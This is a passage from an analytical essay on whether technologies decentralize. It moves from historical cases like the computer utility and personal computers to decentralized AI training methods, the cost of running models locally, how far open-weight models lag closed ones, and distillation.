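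The four cases are not a fair sample, and nobody has a complete list of decentralization forecasts from which to draw one. Suppose people had made 40 such forecasts and half had come true. Four drawn at random would all be failures about one time in 19, but somebody looking for failures could find four every time. We would learn almost nothing about the other 36 from that search, so our estimate of how often such forecasts fail should stay where it was before, which under Laplace's assumptions is one half.

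The cases also aren't independent, since, as Schrape found, people carried the same hope from one technology to the next. It isn't clear how many cases there are, either. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* explains that a forecaster using the rule to estimate the chance of a pandemic gets different answers depending on whether past years or past days count as trials. Here, treating peer-to-peer networks and cryptocurrency as one case raises the estimated chance of success to 1/5, while counting six waves of enthusiasm from Schrape's history, all failures, lowers it to 1/8.

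Scoring the forecasts is no easier. *The Economist* suggested that printers might in time make almost anything anywhere, but it gave no date, so the forecast can't yet have failed. Pettis's forecast of a printer in every American home within five years plainly did fail. A list of failures will therefore tend to include the more specific forecasts. Partial successes are even harder to score. Someone impressed by rooftop solar in Australia, or by solar growth in Pakistan, could reasonably count home power as a success, which would double the estimated chance that the next forecast succeeds from 1/6 to 1/3.

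This weakens the argument from counting failures much more than it weakens the explanation that increasing returns caused the failures. To test the explanation, we need cases where small units prevailed, or where people expected centralization and it didn't happen.

### The computer utility

In 1964 computers were expensive, and few people had used one. Greenberger (1964), who taught management at MIT, expected companies to sell computing over communication lines, much as utilities sell electricity. In *The Computers of Tomorrow*, he described customers using simple terminals connected to a central site that did the computing. He thought this service might be as common by 2000 as the telephone was then. He also thought that if private companies provided it, "one or two firms of giant proportions" would probably dominate the industry.

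Greenberger's reasoning resembled Insull's. Nobody can store computation for later, so a supplier has to own enough equipment to meet peak demand. The supplier would also have to write and maintain an enormous program to run the service, and it would be wasteful for many companies to do this separately. Greenberger thought these costs might justify a regulated monopoly. But experiments with time-sharing, in which many people use one computer at once, had already shown that switching between users could raise the cost to several times what a simple calculation implied. Greenberger expected new machines to fix this.

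A rule of thumb also favoured big computers. In 1953 Herb Grosch proposed that a computer's price rises with the square root of its speed. If 100 people each buy an identical machine for one unit of money, they spend 100 units. One machine as fast as all 100 combined costs √100, or 10 units, so sharing it cuts each person's bill by 90%.

Early data seemed to support Grosch's law, though The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) calls this partly luck. Kenneth Knight fitted one trend to computers from several years and got close to Grosch's figure, but the individual years didn't fit it well.

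In 1967 the US military's computing research office spent an estimated $12 million or more on over a dozen time-sharing projects, according to *History of Computer Communications*. *Economic Perspectives on the History of the Computer Time-Sharing Industry* (Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz, 2008) shows that commercial time-sharing became a major part of the computer services industry and remained so until the early 1980s, when the personal computer made it obsolete.

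### How small computers won

The microprocessor, which puts a computer's central processor on one chip, came out of an order for calculator parts. Langlois (2021), in *Disintermediation*, describes how the Japanese firm Busicom asked Intel in 1969 for a set of special-purpose chips. Ted Hoff, the engineer in charge, thought the design too complicated and suggested one general-purpose chip that software could adapt to different jobs. Intel had it working by 1971, and in 1974 the company released the 8080, which was powerful enough for a small computer.

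In January 1975 a tiny company in Albuquerque announced the Altair, a computer kit that sold for $379. Its 8080 processor alone had a list price of $360, but the company's founder, Ed Roberts, had negotiated a price of $75 by buying in volume. Roberts had told the bank he would sell 400 kits, and he received about 4,000 orders. The assembled machine was a box with lights and switches, but it had slots for extra equipment, which other small firms soon began to make. Langlois thinks the design had to be open, because no company in this business could afford to build a complete system.

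Many of the hobbyists also had political hopes. Lee Felsenstein, who led meetings of the Homebrew Computer Club near Stanford, wanted personal computers "so that we could free ourselves from the constraints of institutions". He expected the Altair's open standard to take over, but it didn't, because most people didn't want to assemble a computer. Steve Jobs reckoned that for every hobbyist there were a thousand people who wanted a machine ready to run. The Apple II, which came out in 1977 in a plastic case with a keyboard, was ready to use but kept eight expansion slots. Apple's revenue grew from $750,000 that year to $983 million in 1983.

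The makers of home 3D printers had the same idea as computer makers, but computer makers had a better product. Mass production already supplied cheap plastic brackets, but it had produced no cheap substitute for having a computer. Computer owners also had less reason to share. Insull's customers gained from sharing generators because generators were expensive, but processors became cheap enough that leaving one idle all night cost its owner almost nothing. Steve Wozniak, who designed Apple's first machines, paid about $25 for each processor.

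With the arrival of small computers, a bigger machine also no longer always gave more computing power for the money. *Economies of scale in computing*, a study of prices and performance in the 1980s, found that a computer's cost rose roughly in proportion to its power. *Grosch's law re-revisited* found that the law still seemed to hold among computers of the same class but not between classes. Under either finding, a buyer choosing between a microcomputer and a share of a mainframe could no longer assume that the mainframe was cheaper for the same computing power.

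Personal computers spread the ownership and everyday control of computing, but a few companies made the processors, because the economies of scale had moved to the chip factories.

### What the cloud took back

The computer utility would have looked like a failed forecast in 1990, but it looks much better now. In 2008, *Cloud Computing* in Communications of the ACM described the move of programs and data to distant servers as a second coming of time-sharing. People who had wanted control of their own computers were handing much of it to service providers, partly because they no longer had to install and update software or fix problems caused by updates. The services also let them reach their files from anywhere and work on them together.

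Companies have made the same move. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* (2026) reports that companies' own premises held 56% of the world's data-centre capacity in 2018 but only 32% at the end of 2025, when the largest cloud and internet companies had 48%. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon had 26% of the $168 billion market for cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). That is a Nakamoto coefficient of three, fairly close to Greenberger's one or two giants. Greenberger also suggested that big users of computers might enter the business, as the retailer Amazon later did.

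But the cloud has not replaced the personal computer. The capacity figures leave out the laptops and phones that billions of people own, which do a great deal of computing themselves. Even among businesses, cloud services ran 36% of computing workloads in 2025, the same share as companies ran on their own premises, according to an analyst quoted in TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3* (2025). Alex Mirowski, in *At the Electronic Crossroads Once Again*, questions whether a true computer utility has ever existed, in the 1960s or today. Greenberger's forecast probably came half true, decades later than the industry hoped, and a generous judge might one day say the same about forecasts of home power.

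### Encryption and factory motors

Strong encryption is a clearer case of a capability that a government couldn't keep scarce. Cryptography was in practice a government monopoly before the 1970s, according to *Regulating Contested Reality* (Technology's Stories). After the US government failed to contain the RSA algorithm, it tried to shape how people used encryption. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let the authorities obtain a copy of each key. Gizmodo's *The Short Life and Humiliating Death of the Clipper Chip* (2023) reports that businesses boycotted the chip and that it had failed in less than three years.

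*Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* notes that the chip required expensive hardware just as ordinary computers were becoming fast enough to encrypt with software, which anyone could copy. This technical weakness may not have been the only reason the chip failed. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the decisive objection was commercial, because American companies said the policy would hold back their growth abroad. By about 2000 the government had also relaxed its export controls on encryption. Encryption software was easy to copy and a large industry wanted to sell it, which made it about the hardest kind of capability to restrict.

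Electric motors show how one technology can spread power in one place and concentrate it in another. In a 19th-century factory, a single steam engine usually turned iron shafts, and belts connected the shafts to each machine. As Devine explains, all the shafts turned all day even if workers were using only a few machines, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory. Owners first replaced the steam engine with a big motor and kept the shafts, then gave each group of machines its own motor, and finally each machine. Steam provided about 80% of the power for driving machinery in 1900, and electric motors provided 78% by 1929.

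Giving each machine its own motor meant losing the savings from sharing motors among machines. Factories' total drive capacity rose 47% between 1919 and 1929, while their capital grew by less than 8%. Capacity probably grew faster because each motor had to be strong enough for its machine's peak load. Owners accepted this because they could run one machine without turning everything else. Meanwhile, factories increasingly bought their electricity from central stations, so the motors that decentralized power inside the factory also helped centralize its generation.

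### The case for smaller machines

In *The Decentralization of Atoms is Underrated* (2022), Austin Vernon and Stephen Malina argue that physical decentralization is more feasible and more desirable than most people think. Their best example is trucking, which already carries more freight than rail in the United States and earns most of the revenue, even though moving a ton one mile costs 15 to 20 cents by truck and about 5 cents by rail. Trucks are faster and can serve places that don't ship enough to fill a train. Small units that cost three times as much can therefore win customers by offering better service, much as solar panels did where the grid was unreliable.

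Vernon and Malina expect driverless electric trucks to match rail on cost as well. By their figures, wages are half the cost of trucking, and fuel and maintenance are another 32%. Eliminating wages and halving fuel and maintenance would leave 34% of today's cost, or 5 to 7 cents. But one company could run all those trucks from one control room, so control might become more concentrated even as the hardware spreads out. Their other examples include small electric aircraft, home-made vaccines and hobby biology, all of which were mostly hopes when they wrote. Like the list of four failures, their list of examples was chosen to support a point.

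### Comparing the cases

| Case | Does unit cost fall with size? | Does use depend on others? | Owner's upkeep | Can people copy it? | Law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home power | Yes, strongly in the US | Little | Low | No | Mostly subsidies | Many roofs, but large plants grew faster in the US |
| Desktop manufacturing | Yes, for most goods | No | High, now lower | Designs only | Few limits | Factories kept mass production |
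| Peer-to-peer networks | Yes, for central services | Yes | Low | The program, but not its users | Lawsuits | New centres |
| Copied music files | No | Only to get the first copy | Low | Yes | Mostly illegal | Spread beyond recall |
| Cryptocurrency | Yes, for mining | Yes | High without an intermediary | The program, but not its users | Varied | Shared ledger, concentrated services |
| Personal computers | Not for processors by the 1980s | Little at first | High, now lower | Software only | Few limits | Spread, then lost some work to the cloud |
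| Encryption | No | For messages | Low once built in | Yes | Restricted, then relaxed | Spread |
| Factory motors | Not inside the factory | On a power supply | Low | No | Few limits | Motors spread, generation concentrated |

The outcomes track most closely whether unit costs fall as suppliers grow. The first three cases and cryptocurrency mostly stayed central or grew new centres, and in all four, large suppliers had lower costs. In the other four, large suppliers had little or no cost advantage, and small units spread. Ease of copying mainly explains why music files and encryption were very hard to withdraw, even when the law opposed them. Anyone could copy a file-sharing program too, but its network still acquired centres. The need for upkeep doesn't explain the initial spread well, since early personal computers needed plenty of it, but it helps explain what people later moved to the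 cloud. Dependence on others and legal treatment fit the outcomes less well.

This is weak evidence. If a coin toss decided whether a feature was present in each case, the feature would still match at least seven of the eight outcomes, in one direction or the other, 7% of the time. With five such features, the chance that at least one would do so is about 30%. These figures also assume that the entries are random, but whoever fills in such a table already knows how each case ended, and several entries could go either way. Unit cost deserves more trust than the table alone can justify, because Rosenthal and Arthur described a mechanism behind it without reference to most of these cases.

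### The hardware hackers and AI

In *All Watched Over* (2026), Boaz Barak asks what became of the hopes of people like Felsenstein, who disliked the giant computers of the 1960s and believed that small, cheap ones could free people. Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, sees today's AI as closer to the mainframes, because more computing makes models more capable, so developers keep building larger data centres. He fears that power may concentrate by default, in a few companies or in the AI itself. But he insists that this is a choice, and that citizens and legislators can give up some efficiency or safety to preserve people's autonomy. He recalls that governments have used real threats, such as Soviet spies in the McCarthy period, to justify taking away freedoms, and that the trade later looked bad.

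The history of the personal computer supports only part of this. The hackers' politics influenced who built the first machines and how open they were, but the chip that made those machines affordable came from a calculator order. Before people could afford their own computers, the hackers had to share them. Technics History's *Interactive Computing* (2025) recounts that Felsenstein also worked on Community Memory, a bulletin board used through public terminals in the San Francisco area. If nothing comparable to the microprocessor makes small-scale training competitive, people who want to disperse frontier AI will have to keep paying extra for it. They could instead follow Community Memory's example and try to share control of large machines, which wouldn't need to get any smaller.

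## Whether frontier AI can be trained and run on scattered machines

So far, nothing has decentralized AI training the way the microprocessor decentralized computing, but researchers have found ways for distant machines to train one model together over slow connections. If ordinary internet links were good enough, training a frontier model would no longer require a building full of chips, and people could pool hardware they already own.

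### Why training needs fast links

The simplest way to share the work is to give every machine a copy of the model. At each step, each machine processes its own portion of the training data and calculates how every weight should change. The machines then average these changes so all the copies stay identical. Each exchange is therefore about as large as the model, and a training run can have 100,000 steps or more.

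Suppose a model has 10 billion weights and each machine sends two bytes per weight, which makes 20 gigabytes per step.

| Connection | Speed | One exchange | 100,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home upload | 60 megabits per second | 44 minutes | 8.5 years |
| Between machines in a data centre | 50 gigabytes per second | 0.4 seconds | 11 hours |
| Between chips in one machine | 500 gigabytes per second | 0.04 seconds | 1 hour |

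The home speed is the typical figure in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), and the other two speeds fall within the ranges in *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026). The table covers only sending data, though machines also have to receive it. Epoch AI calculates that training a model with 671 billion weights this way over home connections would take 5,000 years.

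The machines also have to wait for the slowest one at every step, and one failure can stop them all. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A company that owns the whole cluster can swap in a spare and restart from a saved copy, but a network of volunteers can't control who leaves or when.

### Training with fewer exchanges

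DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each site work alone for long periods:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and trains on its own data for, say, 500 steps.
2. Each site calculates how far every weight has moved since the start.
3. The sites average these movements and update the shared model in that direction, carrying over some momentum from earlier rounds.
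4. Every site takes the new weights and starts again.

In the example, this cuts 100,000 exchanges to 200, and the time they take from 8.5 years to about six days. Sending each number with 4 bits instead of 16 would cut that to a day and a half. Sites can also send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later round. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) sent 64 of every 4,096 values, at 2 bits each, which made each exchange more than 146 times smaller. A later version of DiLoCo sends the model in pieces while training continues, so the chips spend less time waiting.

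These savings reduce the quality of the trained model, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. In the original DiLoCo experiments, the loss of quality was small with 500 steps between exchanges, but it grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is like dividing the training compute by 1.5. If the same pattern continued, a network of 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model, though this extrapolates a long way from eight sites.

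DiLoCo also requires each site to hold the whole model in memory. The alternative is to give each machine a few of the model's layers and pass the intermediate results from one machine to the next. These results are too large for home connections, but Pluralis, a company that develops this approach, compresses them about a hundredfold.

### Runs over the internet

According to Epoch AI's study, the three largest decentralized training runs up to December 2025 were INTELLECT-1 by Prime Intellect, Consilience by Nous Research, and an 8-billion-parameter model by Pluralis. All three companies hope to reduce big developers' control over AI. But frontier models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4, used about 1,000 times as much compute as these runs.

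The largest training runs over the internet started from a small base but had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. Epoch AI calculated that if both rates held, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five and a half years, in the middle of 2031.

Epoch AI expects the shortage of chips to be a bigger obstacle than slow connections. At its peak, Folding@home's volunteer network could have completed a training run similar in scale to GPT-4's, about 2×10²⁵ operations, in 100 days. Bitcoin's mining network contains about $30 billion of equipment, and the same sum could build a data centre able to train a model with 3×10²⁷ operations. From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that training runs over the internet could grow 50- to 5,000-fold but are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade. It thinks the present growth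 could last three to six years. That estimate seems high, because at the present rate of 20-fold a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years.

Several larger or more open runs have followed. The table adds Marin, an open project that doesn't train over the internet, for comparison.

| Run | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Compute (operations) | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
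| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10²² | Up to 112 H100 chips at 14 sites |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 5×10²³ | Up to 20 contributors at a time, with at least 8 B200 chips each |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3×10²² | Mostly consumer graphics cards, up to about 60 outside machines at a time |
| Marin | 535 billion (23 billion active) | 18 trillion | 2.7×10²⁴ | 11 tightly linked racks |

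*The figure for Covenant-72B assumes six operations per parameter per token.*

Covenant-72B shows how much the engineering has improved. With uploads limited to 110 megabits per second, contributors' machines trained for 20 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds, so they were training 94.5% of the time. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as much text as Covenant-72B, scored 65.6%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it "a bit old fashioned" in 2026 (Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*).

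Covenant-72B's compute was within the range that Epoch AI had given for the earlier runs, so it did little to close the 1,000-fold gap, and the frontier has advanced since Grok 4. Covenant-72B may no longer be the largest decentralized run. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes plans for a much bigger one on the same cryptocurrency network.

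Anyone could apply to join Covenant-72B, but few households own a server with eight B200s. Pluralis-8B, which ran from May to June 2026, came closer to pooling ordinary people's machines. Long, who had proposed giving contributors shares in a model, helped write *Agora*, the report on the run. Over 40 days, 330 outside machines took part, and the network produced 63% as much training per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s. But contributors needed at least 80 gigabytes of RAM, and the median machine had 504, far more than a normal home computer has. Of the 612 internet addresses that applied, 208 got in. The others missed out mostly because Pluralis had capped the number of places.

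The Pluralis and Covenant-72B runs both used scattered machines with many owners, but control was less dispersed. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party holds the complete model under the design Pluralis used. In this run, however, Pluralis alone ran the first and last groups of layers and kept four machines in each group between them, so it could presumably have assembled the whole model. It also decided which machines to admit. In the Covenant-72B run, contributors exchanged updates through Cloudflare's storage service, and a validator chose which updates to count.

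A more radical design tries to remove most of the communication between layers. In ordinary training, a layer near the start of a model can't adjust its weights until an error signal has passed back through every later layer. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, divide the model into blocks and train each one to remove noise added to the correct answer. Each block handles a different amount of noise. A machine can therefore train one block without waiting for the others, and needs memory for only that block.

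In a small test, BlockTrain did almost as well as ordinary training, with a prediction error of 1.359 compared with 1.32 for the ordinary method. But the model had only about 40 million parameters, about 1/1,800 as many as Covenant-72B, and was trained on a single machine. A short run on three computers connected by the internet reached an error of 1.811. The paper also describes a speed test of a model with 75.8 billion parameters, but its weights were random rather than trained. Nobody has yet used BlockTrain to train a model at a scale relevant to frontier AI.

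Marin planned to use more than five times as much compute as Covenant-72B, on donated chips. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) reports that the chips came from a foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the racks are Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 systems, which hold 72 chips each. The project publishes its code, experiments and training logs as it goes. This shows that a project can open its research to outsiders without scattering its hardware, though Marin depended on a gift from the head of the company that dominates the chip market.

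### One company, several sites

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed training, in which one organization coordinates several distant sites, from decentralized training, in which a community supplies the machines and nobody coordinates them centrally. No run had fully met the second definition when they wrote in 2025, and Pluralis-8B wouldn't meet it either.

Large companies already use distributed training. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, as Google did with Gemini 1.5. They do this mainly because enough electricity is easier to find in several places than in one. Forecasters expect the largest training runs to need five gigawatts by 2030, which Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* compares to the consumption of New York City. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that limits on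 power and cooling are now pushing the biggest clusters beyond single data centres.

These companies can afford connections that no household could. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart. The link can carry 136 terabits per second, according to *Scaling AI Across Sites* (WEKA, 2026), a page from one of the suppliers. That is more than two million times the speed of a typical home upload, and enough to carry the 20-gigabyte update from the earlier example in about a thousandth of a second.

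Low-communication methods help these companies too. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, adds a central synchronizer that combines updates from whichever sites are ready, so one site's failure doesn't stop the others. Google simulated 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, which meant a failure somewhere every 26 seconds. With eight independent sites, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 27% for a conventional cluster. The fairer comparison is probably with a single cluster that can continue with fewer chips after a failure, which spent 58%. Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, according to NeuronFeed's *google deepmind unveils decoupled diloco for distributed ai training*.

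The compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own enough compute for a frontier model, even counting all of each company's sites together.

Reinforcement learning may be easier to decentralize. In this stage of training, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Machines can generate attempts independently and send back only the results, even if their copies of the model are a few steps out of date. Prime Intellect used more than 800 contributed machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, and generating attempts took four times as much compute as adjusting the weights. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though the decentralized training may not have been the cause. Prime Intellect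 then trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster. Still, if reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of frontier training, more of the work will suit scattered machines.

### Shared servers and private machines

Scattered machines can run a finished model much more easily than they can train one, because running it requires no exchange of updates. The harder problem with running models this way is cost.

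A language model normally writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read all the active weights from memory, which in some models, like Marin's, are only part of the total. If the active weights total 100 gigabytes and the memory can supply one terabyte per second, each token takes at least a tenth of a second. One user therefore gets at most ten tokens a second, while most of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused.

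If 64 people are using the model at once, the chip can apply each weight it reads to all 64 conversations, which is called batching. Each person still gets up to ten tokens a second, so the machine produces up to 640. The benefit levels off once the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights, or once the conversations fill the memory. It is also smaller for models that activate different weights for different tokens, because the users then share fewer of the reads.

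Suppose the machine costs 80 cents an hour to own, whether or not anyone uses it, and another 20 cents an hour in electricity when it is in use.

| Use | Hours busy per day | Tokens per day | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user, all day | 24 | 864,000 | $27.78 |
| One user, one hour a day | 1 | 36,000 | $539 |
| 64 users at a time, half the day | 12 | 27.6 million | $0.78 |

Most of the difference between the first row and the last comes from batching, which lets an AI provider use one read of the weights for dozens of customers, whereas Insull could sell each kilowatt-hour to only one. Idle time makes the private machine's position about 19 times worse.

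But hardly anyone would buy such a machine for an hour's use a day. A more realistic private user runs a small model on a laptop. If the model's weights take up 4 gigabytes and the laptop can read 100 gigabytes per second from memory, it can generate up to 25 tokens a second, faster than most people read. The owner already has the laptop for other purposes, so the extra cost is mainly electricity. At 30 watts and 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, a million tokens cost about 6 cents. A provider could run the same model for even less, but few customers would switch to save a few cents. Large providers keep their cost advantage for models that don't fit on a laptop.

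A single user can also benefit from batching. Someone who runs 64 AI agents on separate tasks can share each read of the model's weights among them, and the agents can keep working overnight. This would remove much of the provider's advantage for a business with a steady supply of such work and a machine with enough memory, but most households don't have that many tasks to run at once.

Some people have reasons to pay more for a private copy of a model. A doctor or lawyer may not want clients' records to leave the office. A factory may need a model that keeps working when the internet connection fails. A private copy also remains available if a company retires the model or a government orders the company to stop offering it, as happened to Fable by Trask's account. Providers can meet some of these concerns with contracts or dedicated servers, but customers still have to trust the provider.

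Pooling several homes' computers to run one large model works less well, because each token has to cross the internet between machines before the next one can start. Toth and Oprisa tested this with three computers in different places and got about 2.8 tokens a second. BlockTrain was over 100 times faster in some of their tests because it produces a whole passage in one pass. But those tests also used random weights, so they don't show that the text would be good.

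### What catching up would look like

Decentralized training will have caught up when a network of independent owners trains a model that matches the leading companies' newest models in independent tests, and then repeats this with the next generation. The network would have to train the model from scratch rather than improve somebody else's weights. No single member should supply most of the chips or decide who may join.

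An earlier sign would be a much larger decentralized run. Covenant-72B used about 5×10²³ operations. If the growth that Epoch AI measured continues, somebody should complete a decentralized run of about 10²⁵ operations by March 2027, which would still be about a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute. If nobody gets close to 10²⁵ by then, the 2031 date for catching up is probably too early.

For inference, the useful measure is where people run difficult work, such as long programming tasks. If businesses moved their hardest tasks from the leading companies' services to their own machines while those services were still cheap and available, that would be a clear sign of decentralization.

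## How quickly capabilities leave the leading developers

People who can't train a frontier model can download one that someone else trained. A company can also train its own model on the answers of a leading developer's model, or wait until better chips and algorithms make an equally capable model affordable to train. Rules that bind only the leading developers cover everyone with a given capability until one of these things happens, so it matters a great deal how long that takes.

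### The lag of open-weight models

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. By that score, the best open-weight model available was on average four months behind the leading model from January 1 to May 28, 2026. To measure the lag for each day, Epoch AI found the latest date on which the leading model wasn't significantly better than that day's best open model. This test favors open models, because it counts one as level if it scores higher in just 5% of many recalculations from random samples of the benchmark results. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

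*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, measures the lag on 17 benchmarks as the number of months between a closed model first reaching a given score, say 40%, and an open model reaching it. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's open-weight R1 passed them in January 2025, so each counts as a lag of 4.3 months. The lag is almost twice as long on the eight benchmarks whose questions are at least partly private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. Some of that difference may arise because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which can make the models perform slightly worse.

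Two government bodies run their own tests. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking, as does the October estimate for GLM-5.3 in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
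|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Combined score, January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |

The sources disagree about whether the lag behind the leading developers is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's estimate has risen slightly from three months, its figure for 2023 to October 2025. In the LessWrong analysis, the lag was smallest when R1 appeared and has grown since. But by UK AISI's tests, the lag in hacking has shrunk; it was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

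*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that open models catch up twice as fast in each new "era" of AI. An open model took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model, but only 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper treats as the start of the era of AI agents. These figures measure how quickly others copy a breakthrough, and the leaders have usually moved on by then. Three eras are also a very small sample for a trend. I put more weight on the private benchmarks, which point the other way, but no series here is long or clean enough to settle the question.

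### What public tests miss

In October 2026 the lag seemed to have almost disappeared. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The weights were available by early November (TechNode, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*). *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind only Opus 5.5 with 58, and that no open-weight model had come so close before.

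Amazon (2026) then published a broader comparison when it released its open-weight model, Ergo, on December 1. The comparison used public tests and private ones drawn from Amazon's businesses. The table includes GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, to show how fast the closed models have improved.

| Test (score out of 100) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Mistral Large 4 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
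| DeepSWE (public) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 59.1 | 69.2 | 71.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (public) | 63.3 | 46.2 | 30.1 | 13.1 | 65.2 |
| AI SWE (private) | 58.6 | 65.4 | 39.4 | 55.3 | 85.3 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (private) | 13.1 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 60.1 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo both beat Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, but Opus leads Kimi by 27 points and Ergo by 20 on AI SWE, which also tests software engineering. Amazon may have trained Ergo on work that resembles its private tests, which would help explain why Ergo beats Kimi on AI SWE, but not why Opus is so far ahead of both. The likelier explanation is that developers of open models train harder towards the public tests. Similarly, Cloutier and colleagues preferred Anthropic's Fable 5 to the earlier Kimi K3 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their chosen benchmarks.

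A fixed benchmark has a maximum score, so the gap between the leading developers and others on it eventually closes, as Fogelson and colleagues showed. The leaders may still be improving at harder work.

Most open-weight developers are further behind the leading developers than the best one is. The French company Mistral's October release, Mistral Large 4, scored lower on AI SWE than GPT-5.5 had. Amazon's open-weight model Ergo may matter more to ordinary businesses. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of Amazon's coding tasks at a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. Ergo fails more than twice as often, but a company that can check the results cheaply might accept that.

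### Why a few months matter

Ergo beats GPT-5.5 on AI SWE, so it is probably no more than about seven months behind the best closed models on that test. A lag of that length can still mean a large difference in capability. Over roughly the same seven months, the best closed score on Amazon's longest tasks rose from 7.3 (GPT-5.5) to 72.6 (Anthropic's Fable 5.2). Fable 5.2 can now finish about three and a half times as many of those tasks as Ergo.

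If the length of task that leading models can finish doubles every *D* months, the longest task that a model *L* months behind can finish is shorter by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*). With a six-month lag, that factor is 1.8 if the doubling time is seven months, 2.8 if it is four, and 8 if it is two. When the doubling time falls, the same lag in months therefore means a larger difference in what people can do with the models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made this point in *On Kimi K3*. He guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, a shorter lag than earlier open models had, but added that "the months are denser now".

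Public comparisons also leave out the time before a developer lets outsiders test its model. According to Cloutier and colleagues, 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They estimate that at most 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable, even if training finished as early as mid-February. Adding 114 days to Epoch AI's four months gives nearly eight months. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, since 114 days is an upper limit and open developers also take time to release their models after training.

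A regulator should count those extra months, because a company can use a model internally before anyone outside knows what it can do. The extra months help people defending computer systems only if the company shares the model early, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

### Distillation

A developer can learn from a closed model without seeing its weights. In distillation, it sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. According to Just Security, Anthropic alleged in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

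In September the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused those companies and three more, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, of distilling American models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed which models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

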